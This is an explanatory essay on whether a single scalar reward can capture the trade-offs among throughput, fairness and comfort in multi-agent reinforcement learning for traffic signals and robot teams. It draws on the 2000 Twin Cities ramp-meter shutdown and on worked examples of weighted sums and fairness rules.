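# Scalar rewards and coordination quality in networked control: trading off efficiency, fairness and comfort

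## Networked control, rewards and the claim under examination

Networked control means running a large system through many small controllers, each responsible for one part of it. Each controller responds to local conditions, and its actions change the conditions its neighbours face a moment later. Traffic signals along a road and robots sharing a floor are examples. One way to build the controllers is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. The people affected rarely judge the system by a single total. Drivers, for example, care about how long a trip takes, whether side streets get their turn, and how often they have to brake. People disagree about whether a single reward can represent all of these concerns, and the disagreement involves several questions that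 need separate answers.

Two examples illustrate the terms. The first is a main road with five signalised junctions in a row, numbered 1 to 5, each with its own controller. The second is a warehouse floor that a team of robots must cross, each using its own sensors to steer to its own destination.

### States, actions and returns

The *state* is the description of the situation that a controller uses to choose an *action*. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) simulated a four-way junction whose controller receives the current green phase, a flag for whether that phase has lasted its minimum time, and the density and queue of vehicles in each lane. Every five seconds, the controller picks one of four phases. A robot's state may be just its position, and its actions may be to step in some direction or pause.

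A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A random policy gives each action a probability. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions.

At each step the controller also receives a reward. At a junction this might be minus the number of waiting vehicles, so that shorter queues give a higher reward. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward after t steps multiplied by γ to the power t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and five-second steps, a vehicle waiting fifty seconds from now counts about a third as much as one waiting now. Traffic varies from day to day, so the same policy yields different returns, and training aims to maximize the expected return. Standard algorithms assume a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action.

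The network is represented as a graph whose links join controllers that affect each other. The *k-hop neighbourhood* of a controller contains every controller within k links of it, including itself. For junction 3, the 1-hop neighbourhood is junctions 2, 3 and 4, and the 2-hop neighbourhood is the whole row. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a controller's next state as depending on its own action and on the current states in its 1-hop neighbourhood. This fits the road well enough, since the vehicles now queuing at junction 2 will soon reach junction 3.

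Each controller has a local reward, and the usual team objective is the average over controllers of their discounted local rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\big]$$

Here N is the number of controllers, π is their joint policy, 𝔼 is the average over chance, and r_{i,t} is the local reward of controller i after t steps, computed from its own current state and action. Suppose that 4, 2, 6, 0 and 3 vehicles wait at the five junctions in the first step. The average local reward is then −3. If three vehicles wait at every junction in the next step, the average is again −3, which the discount factor γ = 0.9 reduces to −2.7, so the total is now −5.7. One number of this kind summarizes the road's whole performance. According to Dai and colleagues, domain experts usually write the local rewards by hand.

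### Several objectives at once

A reward can be a vector, with one entry for each objective, instead of a single number. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a robot a reward vector with entries for avoiding collisions, reaching the goal, efficiency, distance from people and objects, and speed. Each entry has its own return, so a policy receives a separate score for each objective rather than a total.

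Outcomes scored on several objectives are harder to rank than outcomes scored by a single total. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, use the example of two commuters who travel from the same place to the same destination. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, or costs 10 each if they share it. The train costs 5 and takes 30. Sharing a taxi is better than riding in one alone because it costs less and takes no longer. Neither the shared taxi nor the train is better on both objectives, since the taxi is faster and the train is cheaper. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy improves one objective without worsening another. The shared taxi and the train are both Pareto-optimal, but the solitary taxi is not.

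Pareto optimality rules out wasteful options but does not rank those that remain. A timing plan that gives the main road all the green time may be Pareto-optimal, since any improvement for the side streets would make the main road worse off. To choose among the remaining options, somebody has to decide how much of one objective is worth how much of another. A rule that does this by combining the values of the objectives into one number is a *scalarisation*, and a weighted sum is the simplest case.

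### The claim

In the introduction to their paper, Dai and colleagues grant that a robot team's separate objectives, such as reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, are easy to define. But they say the overall quality of coordination involves trade-offs among travel efficiency, smooth paths and cooperation, and they call it "inherently subjective and difficult to capture through a single scalar reward". They say much the same of traffic signals, which must balance throughput, fairness across intersections and passenger comfort. They conclude that people should compare pairs of behaviours instead, and they build a training method on such comparisons.

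This passage is weak evidence. It offers no proof or measurement, and for traffic signals it cites Zhao and colleagues, who tested their method on one simulated junction. Their two scenarios set throughput against carbon emissions and some lanes against others. That work documents that rewards are hard to design, but it cannot show anything about coordination between junctions. The sentence is also worded loosely enough to fit at least five different claims. "Difficult" is much weaker than "impossible", and "inherently subjective" suggests a problem with the people judging more than with the scalar reward.

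### Five claims in one sentence

In its strongest form, the claim is that no scalar reward ranks behaviours correctly. This contradicts the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. It also depends on what "ranks correctly" means, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two standards. The weaker standard only requires the reward to make one desired policy the best, and a Markov reward can always do this if the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The stricter standard requires the reward to put all policies in the right order,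 which is impossible for many tasks. They prefer the stricter standard because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Settling the claim requires a theorem or a counterexample, and no number of traffic simulations can replace one.

A narrower complaint is that weighted sums miss some good compromises. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to researchers who hold that maximising reward is enough for intelligence, points out that a weighted sum will not favour some Pareto-optimal solutions, whatever the weights. This follows from geometry, but it takes evidence to show whether real junctions and robot teams have such compromises and whether anyone wants them. If both are true, the weighted sum is at fault, and another scalar rule, such as one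 based on the worst-off user's outcome, might still pick the right policy.

Perhaps a suitable reward exists but designers cannot write it down. Zhao and colleagues describe reward design as extensive trial and error, in which a poor combination lets the controller pursue one dominant objective and neglect the rest. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a patient with a serious illness. The patient would struggle to state in advance exactly how to weigh the chance of a cure against the side effects for every hypothetical treatment, yet can choose from a short list of real ones. Testing the claim that suitable rewards are hard to write down requires evidence from practice about how often hand-written rewards go wrong, how much tuning they take, and whether another method does better for the same effort. This claim is incompatible with the strongest one, that no suitable scalar reward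 exists, so a success for learned rewards counts against the strongest claim.

Another problem is how the team objective combines local rewards. Four vehicles waiting at each of five junctions give the same average as twenty at one junction and none at the others, though drivers at the crowded junction would not consider the two equal. Collisions between robots depend on the positions of both robots, so a reward computed from a robot's local state cannot register them if that state contains only its own position. The relevant evidence here is a property of the network that people care about and that the sum of local rewards leaves out. Finding such a property would not show that scalar rewards are at fault, because the scalar need not be a sum of local rewards. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish settings with individual rewards from settings with a team reward, where every agent receives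 the same value. A single team reward computed from the state of the whole road could include the longest queue or the number of collisions, but it requires gathering information from the whole network.

The last possibility is that people have no single ranking for a reward to capture. One person might find neither of two traffic plans better, yet not consider them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the view of some philosophers that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable. Using a Markov reward assumes there are no such cases, because the reward ranks every pair of options, if only as equal. A group might also lack a single ranking. Zhao and colleagues observe that when objectives conflict, annotators' preferences depend on implicit weights that differ between annotators and shift over time, so their labels contain more ties and more inconsistency.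 Studies of human judgement bear on this claim, but they have to separate real incomparability from fatigue, carelessness and lack of information.

The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose fits some of these claims much better than others. Their model assumes that a judge comparing two trajectories responds, with some randomness, to the difference between two hidden totals, each a discounted sum of local rewards over the neighbourhood. Such a judge has a scalar reward made up of local ones, so the method makes sense if the difficulty lies in writing the reward down. If people have no ranking, or if sums of local rewards leave out what matters, the model's assumption about judges is false.

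### One number for the outcome, or one at every step

Much of the disagreement comes from using "scalar" for two different things. A scalar evaluation is a single score for a whole outcome once it is complete. A scalar reward, in the sense of the formula above, is more demanding. It is a number assigned at every step, and the discounted sum of these numbers has to reproduce the intended ranking.

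A clear scalar evaluation of a whole day cannot always be expressed as a Markov reward for each step. For example, a junction has two approaches, A and B, with full queues on both all day, and the signal gives four greens. The city scores the day by the number of greens the worse-served approach received. Two greens each scores 2, a split of three and one scores 1, and four greens to one approach scores 0. The state looks the same at every step, so a Markov reward can only assign a fixed amount a to a green for A and b to a green for B. Without discounting, the even split totals 2a + 2b, which is halfway between the 4a and 4b for giving all four greens to one approach. The even split therefore cannot total more than both of those days, although the city's score ranks it above both.

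The designer can avoid this problem by setting the reward at each step to whatever the latest action added to the score so far, so that the rewards add up to the final score. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses this method to show that whenever preferences over histories satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility, some per-step scalar reward reproduces them. However, that reward may depend on the entire history. At the junction, the reward for a green to B is 1 if B is behind and 0 if it is ahead, and the controller cannot tell which is the case from the current queues. Guaranteeing a Markov reward for every such preference requires a further axiom about how preferences behave over time. In practice, the designer can also add a running count of greens to the state, so that the reward again depends only on the current state and action.

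Whole-outcome scores come in two kinds. Rădulescu and colleagues contrast a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time with one who must not be late on any day. The first judges the average over many trips, and the second judges every trip separately. The two approaches agree under a weighted sum, but under other rules they can favour different policies. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, and their results distinguish between scoring a policy and scoring each outcome. For example, a score attached to the policy can express the goal that at least half of all days pass without gridlock, with no credit for doing better than half, but a score attached to each day cannot, because it would keep rewarding further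 improvement. They also show that some strict priority orders, in which the smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any gain on the second, cannot be faithfully represented by a single number, even one attached to the policy.

In a network, a score that is easy to calculate from the full record of the day can be hard to use as a reward. If the city's score depends on the worst-served approach on the entire road, the running counts needed to repair the reward are spread over five junctions. With a 1-hop neighbourhood, the controller at junction 1 receives information only from junction 2, so it cannot tell whether its next green helps the worst-served approach.

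## Efficiency, fairness and comfort as measured quantities

Efficiency, fairness and comfort can each be measured in several ways, and two measures of fairness, for instance, can rank the same pair of signal plans differently. Some measures, such as total delay, are sums over time and travellers. These suit the usual team objective, which is a sum over steps and controllers. Other measures depend on how delay is spread over people or time, and these are harder to turn into a reward for each step.

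### Efficiency

*Throughput* is the number of vehicles that pass a point, or finish their trips, in a given period. *Travel time* is how long a trip takes, and *delay* is the part of it that traffic and signals cause. *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation* (Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin, 2005) defines delay as actual minus desired travel time. Its simulator calculates the desired time from the speed limit and each driver's characteristics. *Queue length* is the number of vehicles waiting at a given moment.

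Queue length summed over time gives total waiting time. For example, fifteen vehicles that wait through a five-second step add 75 vehicle-seconds. A reward of minus the queue length therefore adds up, apart from discounting, to minus the total waiting time. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on training several signals together and found that about a quarter used queue length alone as the reward. However, queue length leaves out the delay to cars that are still moving, such as those crawling at walking pace.

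The measures can also give conflicting results. Two plans that clear the day's traffic by midnight have the same daily throughput, even if people wait longer under one of them. Delay and travel time can even move in opposite directions if the trips completed in the period change. When Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated one afternoon on Highway 169 near Minneapolis, controlling the entrances reduced total delay by 2.1% but increased total travel time by 1.7%.

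Rewards can also count either vehicles or people. Counting vehicles treats a bus with forty passengers as one vehicle and leaves out pedestrians. Only two of the 44 papers used a reward that covered more than vehicles. Zhang and colleagues instead penalise the number of delayed people, whether they are on foot, in cars or on public transport. In seven simulated scenarios from Melbourne, their controller delayed fewer travellers than the methods they compared it with. They describe this as equity because every person counts the same. But the reward is still a total, so it can favour forty bus passengers over ten pedestrians no matter how long the pedestrians have waited.

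### Fairness

Measuring fairness requires choosing which parties to compare and how to compare them. The parties may be drivers, approaches to a junction, whole junctions, pedestrians and motorists, or robots sharing a floor. Suppose a signal plan makes two cars on a side street wait 60 seconds each and twenty cars on the main road wait 6 seconds each. The plan treats the two approaches equally, since each accumulates 120 vehicle-seconds of waiting, but a driver on the side street waits ten times as long as one on the main road.

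Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) distinguish four fairness rules in *FairSCOSCA*. An egalitarian rule favours equal shares, a Rawlsian rule improves the worst case as far as possible, and a utilitarian rule favours the greatest total benefit. The fourth, which they name after the economist John Harsanyi, combines elements of the Rawlsian and utilitarian rules and aims for the best average outcome. They found that most earlier work on fair signals took the egalitarian view, often measuring the standard deviation of delays or travel times. Other studies used the longest delay, or the delay that only 5% of vehicles exceed.

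*Jain's index* is a common egalitarian measure. For amounts x₁ to xₙ it is

$$J(x)=\frac{(x_1+x_2+\cdots+x_n)^2}{n\,(x_1^2+x_2^2+\cdots+x_n^2)}$$

The index equals 1 when all amounts are the same and 1/n when one party has everything. Four vehicles at each of five junctions score 1, while twenty at one junction and none at the others score 0.2, although the average is four in both cases. The index depends only on proportions, so twenty vehicles at every junction also score 1. A controller trained on the index alone would therefore receive the same reward for long queues as for short ones in the same proportions.

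The *max-min rule* ranks outcomes by how the worst-off party fares. For delays, this means making the longest one as short as possible. Unlike Jain's index, it never ranks an outcome higher when everybody is worse off, but helping anyone except the worst-off party does not improve an outcome's rank.

The *alpha-fair* family covers the range between the plain total and the max-min rule. It applies to positive amounts of something good, such as vehicles served per minute:

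$$W_\alpha(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1),\qquad W_1(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log x_i$$

The parameter α sets how much extra weight a party gets for having little. A small gain to party i is weighted by 1/xᵢ^α, where xᵢ is the amount that party already has. With α = 0, it does not matter who receives the gain. With α = 1, a gain counts twice as much for a party that has half as much, and with α = 2 it counts four times as much. As α goes to infinity, only the worst-off party matters.

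*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies a repeated game in which two players can settle on average payoffs of (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2). The same numbers could represent vehicles served per minute on two approaches to a junction.

| Outcome | Sum (α = 0) | Product (α = 1) | Smaller amount (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | **5** | 4 | 1 |
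| (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | **4.5** | 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | **2** |

The product appears in the table because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so both give the same ranking. Each rule selects a different outcome. As α increases, the formula favours (4, 1) up to about 0.67, then (3, 1.5) up to α = 2, where it ties with (2, 2), and (2, 2) above that. A city can't determine which α to use from the traffic data. Asking people may not settle it either, since Stastny and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on which of these rules people prefer as inconclusive.

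Delay is a quantity to minimise, and it can be zero, so it does not fit the formula directly. One can instead add up each driver's delay raised to some power and minimise the total. For two drivers, delays of 1 and 9 minutes have a smaller sum than delays of 6 and 6, but a larger sum of squares (82 against 72), because with squaring each further minute of a driver's delay adds more to the total than the one before.

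These rules differ in how they add up. The sum of squared delays adds over people but not over time. A driver who waits two minutes at each of three junctions has a total delay of six minutes, which contributes 36 to the sum, but squaring the wait at each junction and adding the results gives only 12. Jain's index does not add over people, so fairness within groups does not guarantee fairness between them. If two drivers wait 1 minute each and another two wait 9 minutes each, the index is 1 within each pair but about 0.61 for all four.

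Fairness also depends on whether each day is judged separately or only the average over many days. In *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues use the product rule to show that this choice can reverse the ranking of two policies. The first policy yields (5, 2) or (3, 4) with equal probability, and the second yields (8, 0) or (1, 7). Averaging before taking the product gives (4, 3) and (4.5, 3.5), so the second policy scores higher, with 15.75 against 12. Taking the product of each outcome and then averaging gives 11 for the first policy and 3.5 for the second, so the first scores higher despite its lower average on both counts.

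The amounts in that example are objectives, but they could also be what two side streets receive. Alternating between (11, 0) and (0, 11) looks fair over a month but neglects one of the streets every day. Chouaki and colleagues argue for scoring each run separately when every run has to be acceptable, as when power plants supply a city's neighbourhoods each day. The case seems less clear for daily commuters, who may accept a bad Monday in return for a good Tuesday, than for an ambulance, which makes its trip only once.

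Recent experiments suggest that traffic signals can often become fairer with little loss of efficiency. Riehl and colleagues modified a controller modelled on SCOOT and SCATS, two of the most widely used adaptive signal systems. The original controller gives more green time to the phase whose lanes use their green time most fully. They subtract a penalty that grows exponentially with the waiting time accumulated on the opposing lanes. As they write the formula, the penalty can cancel an extension of the green phase but cannot shorten the phase itself, so they also propose a mechanism that ends a green phase early when a vehicle arriving at a red light would otherwise wait longer than a set limit.

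In a simulation of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, calibrated to real demand, the controller reduced very long waits, inequality in delay and the disadvantage of side roads, with little or no loss of efficiency. The penalty is a compromise between notions of fairness. It adds up the waiting time of all vehicles on a link, so ten drivers who have each waited one minute count as much as one driver who has waited ten minutes.

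*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports a similar result for junctions where robot vehicles decide whether to stop or go. A comparison method without a fairness term left some traffic unserved for 270 to 437 seconds, depending on the share of robot vehicles. Adding a fairness penalty greatly improved fairness without reducing overall efficiency. When fairness can improve without a loss of efficiency, the earlier controller was not Pareto-optimal, so these results are better evidence of slack in existing controllers than of the trade-off that remains once the slack is gone.

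### The ramp-meter shutdown of 2000

Minneapolis–St Paul has tested the trade-off on real drivers. A ramp meter is a traffic light that spaces out vehicles entering a freeway. By 2000 the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) had about 430 ramp meters along some 210 miles of freeway. According to Michalopoulos and colleagues, the control strategy aimed to make the most of freeway capacity and did nothing to limit waits on the ramps. Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014) recounts the department's reasoning that if the freeway carried more traffic at higher speeds with meters than without, the meters were reducing total delay.

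Waits varied widely from ramp to ramp. When Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated the old strategy for one afternoon on Highway 169, the longest wait was 22 minutes at one ramp and 23 seconds at another. Drivers complained that waits were long and unpredictable. In focus groups for the official evaluation, Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), most participants found waits of two to five minutes very acceptable and waits of more than ten minutes quite frustrating. They also saw no clear relation between the wait at a meter and the traffic on the freeway.

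In 2000 the state legislature ordered a shutdown to find out whether the meters worked. The evaluators collected data with the meters on from 11 September to 15 October. MnDOT kept the meters off from 16 October until 8 December. The evaluators skipped the first week so that traffic could adjust, then collected data for another five weeks. They concentrated on four freeway corridors and surveyed travellers by telephone before and during the shutdown.

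Without meters, freeway traffic volume fell 9%, and peak throughput, measured in vehicle-miles, fell 14%. Average speed fell by about seven miles per hour, and a trip along a typical nine-mile test segment took 2.5 minutes (22%) longer. But drivers no longer waited at the ramps, where the average wait had been 2.3 minutes. The two effects nearly cancelled for someone who had faced a meter and drove only that segment. However, 46% of peak travellers had not routinely faced a working meter, and typical freeway trips took about twice as long as the segment.

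Crashes at peak times on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476. Crashes usually increase in late autumn, and the evaluators estimated from earlier years that the season alone would have brought the number to 377. They therefore attribute a 26% increase over that estimate to the shutdown. Because the study compared two consecutive periods, this figure assumes that autumn 2000 was otherwise normal.

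Cambridge Systematics estimated that metering gave travellers a net benefit of $40.0 million a year. Savings in average travel time made up only $247,000 of this, less than 1%. Greater reliability, meaning less unexpected delay, was worth $25.4 million and avoiding crashes $18.2 million, while extra fuel use cost $8.0 million. Judging a controller on average travel time would therefore have missed almost all of the benefit. Reliability, the largest item, also cannot be calculated by adding up values for individual trips, because it depends on how much travel times vary from day to day.

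Levinson and Zhang (2006) found in *Ramp meters on trial* that ramp meters help long trips much more than short ones. A two-freeway version of their analysis, *RAMP METERS ON TRIAL*, reports that on Route 169, trips of more than three exits gained from metering and shorter trips lost. Metering can also favour some places over others. Cambridge Systematics note that Detroit, for equity, metered ramps close to the city centre only in the off-peak direction.

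After a period without the meters, respondents tended to say that traffic had become worse. Yet Cambridge Systematics found that agreement that waits at the meters were too long rose from 6.28 to 6.98 between the two surveys, which used separate samples. Among users of the four corridors, support for changing the system rose from about 60% to 70%, support for bringing it back unchanged fell from about 20% to 10%, and support for a permanent shutdown stayed at about 20%. Most people therefore wanted to keep the meters but with shorter waits. That preference involves two objectives, and neither total delay nor the longest wait measures both.

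MnDOT first brought back a reduced system with fewer meters, shorter hours and faster release of vehicles. US DOT's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that freeway speeds were 5 to 10% lower in 2001 than in 2000. Over the same period, support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% to about 14%. In 2002 MnDOT introduced a new system with limits on waiting. Its *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* gives these limits as four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways. MnDOT still lists both limits among its goals.

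Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated the old and new strategies on two freeways, using traffic from six days of the shutdown. The new strategy, which limited ramp waits, cut the average delay on ramps by 63 to 82% but raised total delay on ramps and freeway together by 31 to 133%. At the ramp with the 22-minute wait, the longest wait fell to under a minute. Three other ramps still exceeded the four-minute limit that day, one of them by more than three minutes.

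Not all of that extra delay was needed to limit waiting, because the two strategies also differed in other ways. Later tuning reduced total travel time by nearly 5% in simulation while keeping the four-minute limit, according to LRRB's *Improving Minneapolis/St. Paul's Ramp Metering System for Smoother Traffic Flow*. US DOT also describes a field test in which a newer strategy improved traffic on both the freeway and the ramps. But efficiency and fairness still conflict to some extent. Zhang and Levinson's *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters* (2005) argues that minimising total travel time gives the most efficient metering and also the least equitable. It proposes minimising a weighted total instead, which is still a scalar objective and under certain assumptions amounts to weighting ramp delay non-linearly, much as squaring does.

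### Comfort

For drivers, the simplest measure of comfort is the number of stops. Another is *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch. Robot designers also use the distance the robot keeps from people and the smoothness of its path, measured for example by the sum of squared turning angles. Whether a measure can be summed over a trip depends on small details of its definition. Squared jerk and the time a robot spends within one metre of somebody can be summed, but the largest jerk and the robot's closest approach to anybody can't, because they are a maximum and a minimum.

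| Measure | Adds over time? | Adds over people? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, waiting time, number of stops | Yes | Yes |
| Squared jerk, time spent close to a person | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of squared personal delays | No | Yes |
| Longest wait, worst jolt, closest approach | No | No |
| Jain's index | No | No |

All of the comfort measures stand in for how people feel, which can be checked by asking them. Qiping Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, had people interact with a mobile robot in virtual reality and rate its performance on a five-point scale, then trained models to predict the ratings. Facial expressions were somewhat useful for this, but the movements of the robot and the people around it were critical. The models were much better at telling good performance from bad than at predicting the exact rating. Measures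 of motion therefore track what people think of a robot, but the study is weak support for treating small differences in such a measure as differences in comfort.

The ramp-meter surveys point to a similar gap for drivers. Respondents remembered waits about twice as long as the peak-period average, and focus-group members told Cambridge Systematics that they would rather keep moving, even slowly, than wait a long time at a meter. Part of the reason was control, since drivers can leave a congested freeway at the next exit but are stuck in a ramp queue. A scalar reward can accommodate this preference by weighting a minute of standing still more heavily than a minute of slow driving.

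Memory poses a harder problem. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and its length matters little. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain in total. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, found a similar pattern in colonoscopy patients, whose later ratings reflected the worst and final minutes and hardly varied with the length of the procedure.

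Suppose a trip has discomfort of 2, 8 and 8 over three minutes, and a second trip is the same but adds a fourth minute at 4. The sums are 18 and 22, so the second trip is worse. If travellers remember a trip by the average of its peak and final discomfort, the scores are 8 and 6, and they remember the second trip as better. No fixed reward for each minute's discomfort can reproduce the remembered ranking in general, because an extra unpleasant minute sometimes improves the memory and sometimes worsens it. Adding the worst discomfort so far to the state would solve this, as the running count of greens did at the junction.

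It is less obvious that a controller should optimise for remembered comfort. Training on it could lead a traffic signal to add a mild delay near the end of a bad trip, which no passenger would welcome if they knew. But people rely on their memories when deciding whether to take the bus again or ask their legislature to switch off the ramp meters. A reasonable compromise is to minimise the total discomfort people experience, and to use remembered discomfort only to choose between plans with similar totals. Such a controller would avoid sharp peaks in discomfort and put unavoidable waits early in the trip. However, the evidence comes from studies of pain, and traffic may differ. Drivers remembered ramp waits bitterly even though these come at the start of a trip.

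Memory also affects the proposal to learn from comparisons. The model of Dai and colleagues discounts later moments, but a judge who has just watched two trajectories, and whose memory follows the peak-end rule, would give extra weight to the last moment.

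## Combining objectives by weights, thresholds and worst cases

Once each objective has its own measure, engineers still need a rule for choosing between plans that do well on different ones. Suppose a junction has three possible timing plans, which produce these average waits:

| Plan | Main road (seconds) | Side road (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 20 |

All three plans are Pareto-optimal, because switching between any two of them shortens the wait on one road and lengthens it on the other. No choice of weights gives B the lowest weighted sum of the two waits, even though B looks like the natural compromise.

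### Weighted sums

One way to combine the two waits is to give the main road's wait a weight w between 0 and 1, give the side road's wait the remaining 1 − w, and choose the plan with the smallest total. The totals are 90 − 80w for A, 60 − 40w for B and 20 + 10w for C. B has a smaller total than A only if w is below 0.75, and a smaller total than C only if w is above 0.8, so no weight selects B. C has the smallest total up to a weight of about 0.78, and A has the smallest above it. A tiny increase in w at that point therefore raises the side road's wait from 20 seconds to 90. This is an extreme example of the sensitivity to weights that designers meet in practice.

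A weighted sum never selects B because it trades one road's seconds for the other's at a fixed rate. Moving from A to B adds 10 seconds on the main road and saves 30 on the side road. Moving from B to C adds another 10 seconds on the main road and saves another 40 on the side road. Any rate that justifies the move to B therefore also justifies the move on to C.

A graph with the main road's wait on one axis and the side road's on the other shows the same thing. Plans with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line, and minimising the total means sliding that line towards the origin as far as it can go while still touching a plan. The segment from A to C passes through (20, 55), so B, at (20, 60), lies on the side away from the origin. The line therefore always passes B before it reaches its final position at A or C. Optimisation researchers call a point like B *unsupported*, meaning that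 it is Pareto-optimal but not the best under any weights.

If w is the main road's share of the traffic, the weighted sum is the average wait per driver, so a city that minimises total delay will never choose B, however the traffic divides between the roads. Other scalar rules do choose B. With squared waits and a weight of 0.9 on the main road, B has the lowest total, at 720, compared with 900 for A and 850 for C. Squaring lets the rate of exchange between the two roads' waits vary with how long the waits are.

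### Alternating between plans

A defender of weighted sums can reply that B is not a very good plan. Running A and C on alternate days gives an average wait of 20 seconds on the main road, the same as B, and 55 seconds on the side road, which is shorter than under B. If only long-run averages matter and the city is free to alternate, B is no longer Pareto-optimal, so failing to find it is not a flaw in the method.

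Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this reply. They consider a controller that has finitely many states and actions and can choose its actions at random, and they measure its expected discounted return on each objective. They show that the set of achievable returns is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. No Pareto-optimal policy is therefore unsupported, since each one maximises the weighted sum of returns for some choice of weights.

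One can prove this by counting the discounted time a policy spends on each action in each state. Every objective's return is a weighted total of these times. Some randomised policy produces any given blend of two policies' times, and therefore the same blend of their returns. As Lu and colleagues point out, researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set of returns was irregular and had blamed weighted sums for missing parts of it.

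Under the theorem, a plan can be among the best at some weight without being the one that training selects. At w = 7/9, plans A and C and every alternation between them have the same total. At any other weight, however close, A alone or C alone is best. A designer who wants the even split cannot get it by choosing weights, because even the exact weight gives training no reason to prefer one mixture to another. Lu and colleagues break the ties by adding a term to the reward that favours spreading the choice over several actions.

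Alternation also doesn't help people who care about each day's wait. Suppose the waits in the example are the same every day a plan runs, and a driver on the side road will miss a train if the wait is longer than 75 seconds. Under alternation the driver waits 90 seconds every other day and misses the train, even though the average wait is only 55 seconds. B and C both keep the wait under the limit every day, at 60 and 20 seconds, but B is better for the main road.

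The convexity theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns expected returns. Weighted sums lose nothing for commuters who care only about their average wait, but they may miss the best plan for those who need every day to be acceptable. The Minneapolis–St Paul evaluation gives some reason to take the second group seriously, since the largest benefit it estimated from ramp meters was more reliable travel times.

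### Limits and priorities

Another rule, based on the driver's requirement, is to minimize the main road's wait while keeping the side road's wait below a limit. If the limit is 75 seconds on every day, A is ruled out, and B is better than C because its main-road wait is 20 seconds rather than 30.

If the limit applies only to the long-run average, the best schedule instead runs A on eleven days out of fourteen and C on the other three. The average wait is 14.3 seconds on the main road and exactly 75 on the side road, so the schedule meets the limit even though side-road drivers wait 90 seconds on most days.

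Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits averages. A common method subtracts a penalty for the limited quantity from the reward, raising the penalty's weight while the quantity is above the limit and lowering it while the quantity is below. At any moment the controller is still maximising a weighted sum, so this method cannot settle on B either. In the example, the penalty's weight settles where a second on the side road counts for 2/7 of a second on the main road, which is again where A and C tie.

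Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, argue that constrained formulations can break the step-by-step reasoning that standard algorithms rely on and are not robust to hostile disturbances. They also criticise hand-tuned weights, which take many simulations to find and may not be the best available. Their method starts from a target region for the average results and keeps adjusting the weights so that they point from the current average towards the nearest part of that region.

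For example, let the target be at most 25 seconds on the main road and 60 on the side road. After one day of A, the average is (10, 90). Only the side road misses its target, so it gets all the weight, which selects C for the next day. The average becomes (20, 55), which meets the target. Misra and colleagues prove that the long-run average ends up within a bounded distance of the target, whatever the disturbances, and that the bound depends on how well the controller learns. But this guarantee again applies only to averages, so individual days can still be bad.

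Limits also have drawbacks. Someone has to pick the number, and a small change in it can have a large effect. Lowering a daily limit from 60 seconds to 59 replaces plan B with plan C and adds 10 seconds to the main road's wait, and no plan meets a limit of 15 seconds. A plan also gets no credit for doing better than the limit requires.

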